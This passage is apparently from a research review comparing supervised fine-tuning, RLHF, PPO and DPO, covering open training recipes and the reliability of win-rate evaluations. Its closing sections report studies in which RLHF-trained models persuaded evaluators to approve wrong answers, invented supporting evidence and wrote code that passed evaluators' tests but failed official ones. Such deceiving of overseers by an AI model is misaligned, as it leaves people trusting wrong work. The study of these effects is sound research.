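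Meta's experience with Llama 2 points in the same direction but doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The team checked 180 examples and found that its SFT model's answers were often competitive with those its annotators wrote, so it moved the annotators from writing answers to comparing them. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, which is probably the best argument for a preference stage.

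Meta then trained five successive versions with RLHF. By the third, its own reward models rated the Llama 2 chat model above ChatGPT for both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. But each round also had new preference data and a better reward model, and Meta used PPO only in the last one. The earlier rounds fine-tuned the model on its own highest-scoring answers. Meta didn't train a parallel series in which annotators spent the same time writing more demonstrations.

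The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Rhyming improved after Meta added the best answers from those versions back into the training data.

### Can a 1.3B model beat one 100 times larger?

None of these studies repeats InstructGPT's most quoted result, that labellers preferred a tuned 1.3B model to the untuned 175B GPT-3. They mostly compare models with others of the same size or with commercial assistants. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison was unusually clean because both models had the same architecture. Today a small model might beat GPT-3 simply because of better pretraining.

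The result depends heavily on the comparison being with an untuned model. Pretrained models often repeat the question or make up new ones, as Lin and colleagues describe, so a small model can win just by attempting the task. Applied to the AlpacaFarm results, the same log-odds calculation implies that people would prefer the SFT model to untuned LLaMA about 92% of the time, and the PPO model about 95% of the time. Almost any instruction training looks impressive against an untuned model, and the comparison shows little of what reinforcement learning adds.

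Few-shot prompting alone removes about half of the 175B InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, measured in log-odds. InstructGPT's outputs are preferred to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (log-odds 1.73) and to few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time (0.90).

Ouyang and colleagues don't make the stronger claim that the 1.3B model beats the 175B SFT model. The closest support for it comes from earlier work on Reddit summaries, where a 1.3B model trained with human feedback did better than a purely supervised model ten times its size. But summarisation is a narrow task that gives larger models less room to use their other knowledge. It seems likely that tuning can make up for a large difference in size when the larger model is untuned, but much less likely that RLHF can make up for a 100-fold difference when both models have had good SFT.

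### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The main distinction that *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws between the two methods is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of experts' answers. RLHF also adds human comparisons of answers, so testing InstructGPT against its SFT baseline doesn't show which change helped.

*RLSR* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 18 benchmarks, using the same demonstrations for both. In reinforcement learning, the reward is higher when the model's answer is closer in meaning to the demonstration. This closeness is measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

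| Model | Wins over SFT, first dataset | Wins over SFT, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Qwen 32B | 13 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen 32B, with better embeddings | 15 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help even without preference data, although the counts don't show how large the gains were. Some of the counts are also weak evidence on their own, since reinforcement learning would win on at least 12 of 18 benchmarks about one time in eight if the two methods were equally good and the benchmarks were independent. The improvement from better embeddings suggests that reward quality limits the 32B model.

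Newer recipes also use reinforcement learning for a different purpose. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with SFT, then trains on preference pairs with DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preference stage uses about a million pairs and mostly improves how the model chats, while the reinforcement learning stage uses only about 10,000 prompts and strengthens core skills such as maths.

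At 8B, that last stage improved on the DPO model in two maths tests and a test of following precise instructions. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its scores on one of the maths tests and the instruction test, so the gains on those two may be slightly overstated. All three gains also come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers rather than from RLHF.

As of 2026, the leading assistants go through many rounds of training, sometimes with several specialised models merged at the end, and their developers don't publish the full details. Outsiders can't test what one of these assistants would be like without reinforcement learning. Public estimates of what reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning still come mostly from much smaller and older models.

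## Is PPO necessary, and what do fully open recipes use instead?

A team can get most of the benefit of preference data without PPO. In careful comparisons, PPO usually performs slightly better than DPO, but DPO is much simpler to run. The best-documented open recipes now use DPO to train on preferences and keep reinforcement learning mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer. These recipes also use preferences from language models instead of people, so they test little of what InstructGPT's labellers contributed.

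### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as InstructGPT's third stage, without the pretraining text. For a prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

$$J(\pi) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy that takes the SFT model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward:

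$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

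Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

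$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the SFT model gives each half the time. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy gives the first answer $e^2$ times as often as the second, or 88% of the time. We can recover the difference in reward from these probabilities, since $0.5\ln(0.88/0.5) - 0.5\ln(0.12/0.5)$ is 1.0.

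DPO needs no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. Each step uses only the probabilities of two stored answers under the policy and the SFT model. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that PPO's four models take up about 56 GB of memory for a 7B policy, not counting what the updates need. DPO's two models take up half as much.

A DPO step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the two answers in the wrong order. The weight on the pair is 0.88 if the scores favor the other answer by 2 points, and 0.12 if they favor the preferred answer by 2 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

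The derivation shows that DPO and PPO have the same best policy for a given reward, but not that either method reaches it. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy would multiply the odds of an answer by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, for each extra point of reward. No real PPO run gets close to that, so the policy it produces depends on how training proceeds and where it stops.

### What happens to answers outside the data?

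DPO's loss covers only the answers in the preference pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, using an example with three possible answers. The SFT model gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible if the policy never gives the second answer, even if it gives the third 90% of the time. PPO would avoid this policy because its KL penalty applies to any answer the policy generates.

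The example is extreme because a real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But Huang and colleagues saw something similar in their DPO runs on Reddit summaries. The implied scores of preferred and rejected summaries both generally fell during training, so even the preferred summaries became less likely than under the SFT model. The lost probability must have gone to text outside the pairs.

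The same runs produced the lower validation accuracy for DPO, at three model sizes with four seeds each. The comparison was fairly strict because the team used the same data order and settings for DPO and the ordinary reward models. Besides the difficulty of changing many token probabilities at once, Huang and colleagues suspect two causes. DPO's loss applies to every token, while the reward model's applies only to the last one, and DPO has an extra setting, $\beta$, which they fixed at 0.05 to match PPO. This accuracy measures how well DPO judges existing summaries, and a policy could be worse at this and still write better summaries.

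### PPO without some of its parts

REINFORCE, a much older reinforcement learning method, keeps the reward model and the sampling but drops most of PPO's other machinery. It treats the whole answer as a single action and changes the policy in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely. There is no value model, no separate advantage for each token and no clipping.

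Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that is minor in RLHF. PPO's designers wanted to stop large, noisy updates from ruining a policy that might start from random behaviour. RLHF starts from an SFT model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy.

Two newer variants sample several answers to each prompt and compare them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping but, as Lambert explains, moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss.

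| Method | Models in memory | Fresh answers during training | What an answer has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | Yes | The value model's prediction at each token |
| REINFORCE | 3 | Yes | A running average of rewards |
| RLOO | 3 | Several per prompt | The average of the other answers |
| GRPO | 3 | Several per prompt | The group average, in standard deviations |
| DPO | 2 | No | The other answer in the stored pair |

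GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a big difference. Take four answers to a prompt:

| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, −1 | 2.67, 0, 0, −2.67 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.13, 0, 0, −0.13 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, so a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers has the same effect as a gap of 2. This should help when a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, which can make ordinary training very slow. Rescaling also amplifies noise, so GRPO is better suited to rewards from a program that marks answers right or wrong than to those from a reward model whose small score differences may be meaningless. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

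Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO's parts by changing them one at a time. Training reached the highest reward with $\lambda$ set to 1, which relies least on the value model's predictions. Turning off clipping did no harm and may have helped slightly, as it had affected less than 5% of each batch on average. This fits Lambert's explanation that clipping does nothing when there is only one update per batch, because the policy hasn't yet changed from the version that generated the answers.

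With GPT-4 as the judge, REINFORCE with a running average beat PPO by 3 points on Reddit summaries. On Anthropic's dialogues, it won by 9 points with one starting model and 23 with another. RLOO with four answers per prompt did better still. The larger gaps are partly due to PPO performing badly in this study.

### Why do the comparisons of PPO and DPO disagree?

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO. In their most controlled test, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs of all the methods combined, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. A faulty reward model therefore can't explain PPO's lower reward.

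They also compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, where people preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 points. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when prompted to consider conciseness, but only 47% otherwise. For dialogue, they tried a public PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia 2.8B, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

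Xu and colleagues modified PPO by normalising the advantages, increasing the batch size from 64, and measuring the KL penalty against a slowly updated copy of the policy instead of a fixed SFT model. On introductory programming problems, the share solved within five attempts rose from 18.0% with ordinary PPO to 44.4% with all three changes. The SFT model solved 38.6%, so a team that tried only ordinary PPO would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

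In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with both methods on the same preference pairs, for each of five datasets. The table lists their results alongside the others.

| Study | Policy and data | PPO | DPO | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, Reddit summaries | 57% | 61% | GPT-4, against Reddit users' summaries |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries | 67.6% | 66.6% | GPT-4, against reference summaries |
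| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama 7B, Anthropic's dialogues | 32.0% | 61.9% | GPT-4, against the preferred answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic's dialogues | 57%, with 21% ties | 55%, with 21% ties | GPT-4, against the preferred answers |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, five datasets | 58.4 | 57.7 | Average over 11 benchmarks |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from PPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO's win rate is roughly similar in the two studies with Llama models, while PPO's is 32% in one and 57% in the other. The studies use different starting models and treat ties differently, but this should affect both DPO and PPO. In the study with the lower figure, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. The PPO run therefore looks weak, which also makes the comparison with REINFORCE less convincing.

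Tuning PPO's settings can't fully explain its lead over DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, ordinary PPO already had an average score of 0.706 from a separate reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Xu and colleagues' three changes raised PPO's score only to 0.718. For dialogue, having a working PPO program may matter more than the last few refinements.

Fresh data explains some of the remaining difference. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which each round trains on new answers generated by the policy and labeled by a reward model. It scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On a safety dataset, DPO with fixed pairs gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's according to the dataset's own evaluation model. Iterative DPO brings back both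 the reward model and the sampling, so this experiment can't show which of the two helped.

Xu and colleagues' most striking result is on competitive programming, where PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and DPO solved none. But the rewards came from test cases, so the result is weak evidence about learning from human preferences. All four studies date from 2023 or 2024 and mostly used models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Their only evidence from human judges is a small comparison of summaries.

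### The data matter more than the algorithm

Ivison and colleagues varied each part of preference training separately, always starting from the same 13B SFT model, which averaged 56.8 on the 11 benchmarks.

| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Worst to best preference dataset, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, same preference data | +0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, same preference data | +0.6 |
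| Adding maths and coding prompts to PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its largest lead was in coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. With Anthropic's human comparisons, the closest of the five datasets to InstructGPT's, it led by only 0.1 points overall. Gaps this small could easily change with another seed.

The team also tried PPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B. The text describes DPO as better, but PPO scored higher in the results, with 64.9 or 65.8 depending on the reward model, against 64.1 for DPO. Another PPO run, with the larger reward model and the added maths and coding prompts, scored 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

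Synthetic preference data worked better than human preference data. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote and rated the answers, raised the average to 61.0. Anthropic's human comparisons gave 58.1 with more than twice as many pairs. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

These results don't establish that models are better labellers than people, because UltraFeedback also has different prompts and answers, and separate ratings for each quality of an answer. HelpSteer, a small human dataset with separate ratings, did almost as well as Anthropic's data with about a seventeenth as many examples. The fairest comparison is within AlpacaFarm, where human preferences scored 56.2 and GPT-4 preferences scored 56.9, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large. Part of the test may also favour synthetic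 labels, because a language model judges the AlpacaEval benchmarks.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the most complete recipes. *Tulu 3* aimed to improve on earlier open models, which did well on chat tests but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions. Its last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, still uses PPO and, according to Lambert, starts its value model from a reward model, as InstructGPT did. GPT-4o rated the answers for the preference stage. Training started from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released, so outsiders can rerun Ai2's training but can't trace what the model learned in pretraining.

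*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) removed that limitation by applying the Tülu 3 recipe to a fully open pretrained model. Ai2 released the data for pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, along with the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

The current version is Olmo 3, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe at 7B and 32B. One variant, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another, Instruct, answers directly. Each has its own public dataset for every stage, and Ai2 has again released code, checkpoints and logs. For Think, the stages are:

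| Stage | Who or what supplied the answers or rewards | Reported contribution |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Synthetic examples with long reasoning | The starting point for the other two stages |
| DPO | Pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and a weaker one the rejected answer | Better reasoning than SFT alone, and a better start for reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Programs that check the answers; a language model for open-ended chat | Further gains, which continued when the team trained for longer |

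For Instruct, the DPO stage also trains the model to give concise answers. Earlier preference training often encouraged long answers, so the team adjusted answer lengths in the preference pairs to favour concise ones. The model stayed concise through reinforcement learning.

The final 32B Think model scores 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, while OLMo 2's 32B assistant scores 0.9%. It also does better on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark (69.1 against 38.0), but worse on PopQA, a test of factual recall (30.9 against 37.2). Of these tests, AlpacaEval 2 is the closest to what InstructGPT's labellers judged. The Think model also has a new pretrained base and uses written reasoning, so these comparisons don't measure what any one stage added. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight competitor, scores lower than the Think model on the AIME (70.9%) and higher on AlpacaEval 2 (75.6).

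SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about 9 of the 56 days needed to train the 32B model, or 16%, including repeated runs to find good settings. Even allowing for those runs, this is a much larger share than InstructGPT's 2%, so the later stages are no longer a small part of training.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, skipping SFT and DPO, to test more cleanly what reinforcement learning does. When a model's earlier training data are secret, they may include the test questions, and in such cases even spurious rewards have worked as well as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues had all the training data, so they could check for overlaps with the test questions.

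### Where have the people gone?

Olmo 3 Think does not require people to compare two answers at any stage. Language models, instead of human labellers, write the demonstrations and supply the preferences, and programs or language models provide the rewards.

The recipe is easier to rerun without labellers, but a rerun no longer tests whether a reward model can learn from people who disagree on more than a quarter of pairs, or how far PPO can optimize against that reward model before the answers get worse. If another team rebuilds Olmo 3 and gets the same scores, it will have confirmed that the published data and code produce a capable assistant.

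The open recipes still depend indirectly on human judgement, because GPT-4o and similar models used to rate or write answers were themselves trained partly on human feedback. Their developers don't publish the human comparisons, so in that sense the open recipes have a closed component. A team that only wants to repeat the training can still reuse the saved preference pairs.

Ai2's newest releases don't bring back human feedback. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, covers five pretrained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, but no assistant model. A day later, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a 4B research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.

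### Has anyone outside Ai2 rerun a recipe?

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) at KTH in Stockholm reran all the later stages of OLMo 2 1B to study whether one can tell that a model has trained on a particular document. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining with 0.2% of the text chunks replaced, and used Ai2's released run as the control. They then put both models through the official SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning, with identical data, order and seeds.

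The model became slightly better at predicting the inserted documents, and 89% of that average effect remained after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could reconstruct the exact order of the training data and run every later stage, which is the useful result for reproducibility.

Banaei and colleagues compared their two finished models with each other rather than with Ai2's published assistant, because they needed the models they compared to have gone through the same training. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the rerun produced an assistant as good as Ai2's. They plan to release their checkpoints, which would let anyone test them against Ai2's.

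## Do the reported win rates measure better answers?

A win rate measures how often a particular judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The preferred answer is often, but not always, the better one. InstructGPT's answers were almost certainly better than GPT-3's, because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. When both models follow instructions, a lead of a few points may come from longer answers, a more confident tone or errors that the judge missed.

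### From labellers to automatic judges

The judges in InstructGPT's main evaluation came from the same team that supplied the preferences used to train the model. Held-out labellers, who produced no training data, had similar preferences, which suggests that the first group's personal quirks don't explain the win rates. But a second group can't correct for weaknesses that people generally share, such as overlooking a false statement in a fluent answer.

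Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the 175B SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the range. A mid-range baseline makes differences between models easier to see. If a change raises a model's log-odds of winning by 0.4, its win rate against an evenly matched baseline rises from 50% to 60%. Against a baseline it already beats 95% of the time, the same change raises the win rate only to 96.6%.

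The labellers also answered narrower questions about each response, and found that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and followed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less". A model can't meet that kind of limit just by writing more, so this is evidence that the labellers preferred InstructGPT for more than the length of its responses.

Most later studies replaced the labellers with an automatic judge, a language model that compares two answers. AlpacaEval, one of the best-known tests of this kind, has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

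Automatic judges are good at ranking models that differ a lot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes across 38 models. But win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard ran from about 2% to 50%, and a judge that ranks such a wide range of models correctly can still be unreliable when comparing two versions of the same model.

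The AlpacaFarm results described earlier are consistent with this. The human and simulated judges both put PPO about 10 points ahead of SFT with 10,000 training examples. The SFT models trained on 10,000 and 52,000 examples differed by only 2 to 4 points, and the judges disagreed about which was better.

Judges can also favour their own answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. Mistral Large gave the other models higher win rates too, so self-preference explains only part of the gap. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. These judges are from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of their biases may not apply to newer ones. Developers can inflate a model's win rate by tuning it to an automatic judge's known weaknesses.

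### How much of RLHF's gain is length?

RLHF usually makes answers longer, and both people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate length from other improvements. They trained 7B LLaMA models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions; technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences based on users' upvotes; and RLCD, which has dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

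They first sorted the answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each range. If PPO improves answers in ways other than length, the reward should rise within the ranges too. They then ran PPO again without a reward model, using only a score for how close the answer was to a target length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

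For WebGPT, the target $L$ was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 and a 156-token answer scored 1, whatever the text said.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, SFT to PPO (tokens) | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
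| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Simulated AlpacaFarm annotators judged responses to 500 prompts for each dataset, so the win rates have a margin of error of about 4 points. The learned reward model therefore did not do measurably better than the length formula.

The judges may have been rewarding more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its answers were longer, but its win rate was 53%.

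The 2% figure also needs caution because it describes the reward model's scores, not the judges' preferences, and because few SFT and PPO answers on WebGPT were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the reward gain not due to length rose to 15%. Length still accounted for most of the gain.

The reward models appear to have exaggerated people's mild preference for longer answers. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained this way gave answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. So RLHF can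 produce preferred answers without making them longer. On the RLCD dialogues, though, the policy trained this way won only 44% of the time against ordinary PPO.

### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval's correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a formula to the judge's past decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

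Here $\Delta$ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 100 tokens matter less when the answer is already much longer than the baseline. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

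Suppose an RLHF model competes with its SFT baseline on 1,000 equally difficult prompts:

| RLHF answer compared with the SFT answer | Prompts | RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens longer | 700 | 490 (70%) |
| Same length | 200 | 108 (54%) |
| 150 tokens shorter | 100 | 37 (37%) |
| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) |

The raw win rate is 63.5%, but with equal lengths it is only 54%, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 13.5 points to 4. The standard deviation of the length difference is about 100 tokens, and the results fit $\theta = 0.16$ and $\phi = 0.75$. With these values, the formula gives a win rate of $\sigma(0.16 + 0.75\tanh 1.5)$, or 70%, for the longer answers. Without the length term, it gives $\sigma(0.16)$, which is also 54%.

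Correcting for length changes models' win rates substantially. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, so some of their apparent progress probably came from longer answers.

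The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction can overcorrect. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning or a second example, some of its advantage is real, but the formula treats the extra length the same as padding.

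There is good evidence that PPO's advantage in summarization isn't due only to length. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries in their reproduction by length relative to the Reddit users' summaries. The 6.9B PPO policy had a higher win rate than the SFT model in every group. Its win rate also rose with length, which could mean that GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or that longer ones cover the post better.

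This is compatible with the WebGPT result. The reproduction limited summaries to 53 tokens, which left the policy less room to earn reward by writing more, while PPO lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 230. The 2% figure is also about reward, whereas Huang and colleagues compared win rates. Neither study used human judges for these tests.

### Confident answers hide errors

People have trouble finding factual errors in answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves.

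| Style the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The researchers also knew what the experiment was testing and describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two sets of ratings grew from about 5 points to 22, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

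Factual errors also had little influence on overall quality scores. In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 and another group marked the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and statements that contradicted the user's own text lowered it much less. A reward model trained on scores like these would probably penalise such mistakes only weakly.

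Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers more assertive. Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Command was also trained on preference scores, but without reinforcement learning on answers it generated during training. The two models differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't establish whether RLHF caused the difference in assertiveness.

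### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people approve wrong answers more often after RLHF. It used tasks with known right answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, a 7B Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Each group judged 250 questions, with answers from before and after PPO. The researchers trained the reading policies against two reward models, one fitted to earlier judgements of the same task and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

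| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's code.

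Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations and found that most evaluators individually got worse at judging answers, and that the programmers spent slightly more time on the trained model's code than on the original model's. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The main objection concerns the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected that paper's released code and found that the policy received fewer than 500 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened text. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. Training could therefore reward little except persuasion, because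 the policy often lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its argument against the text.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages as in the original experiment but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy.

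Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair description of many labelling jobs, but the paper didn't mention these limits and presented its setup as standard RLHF.

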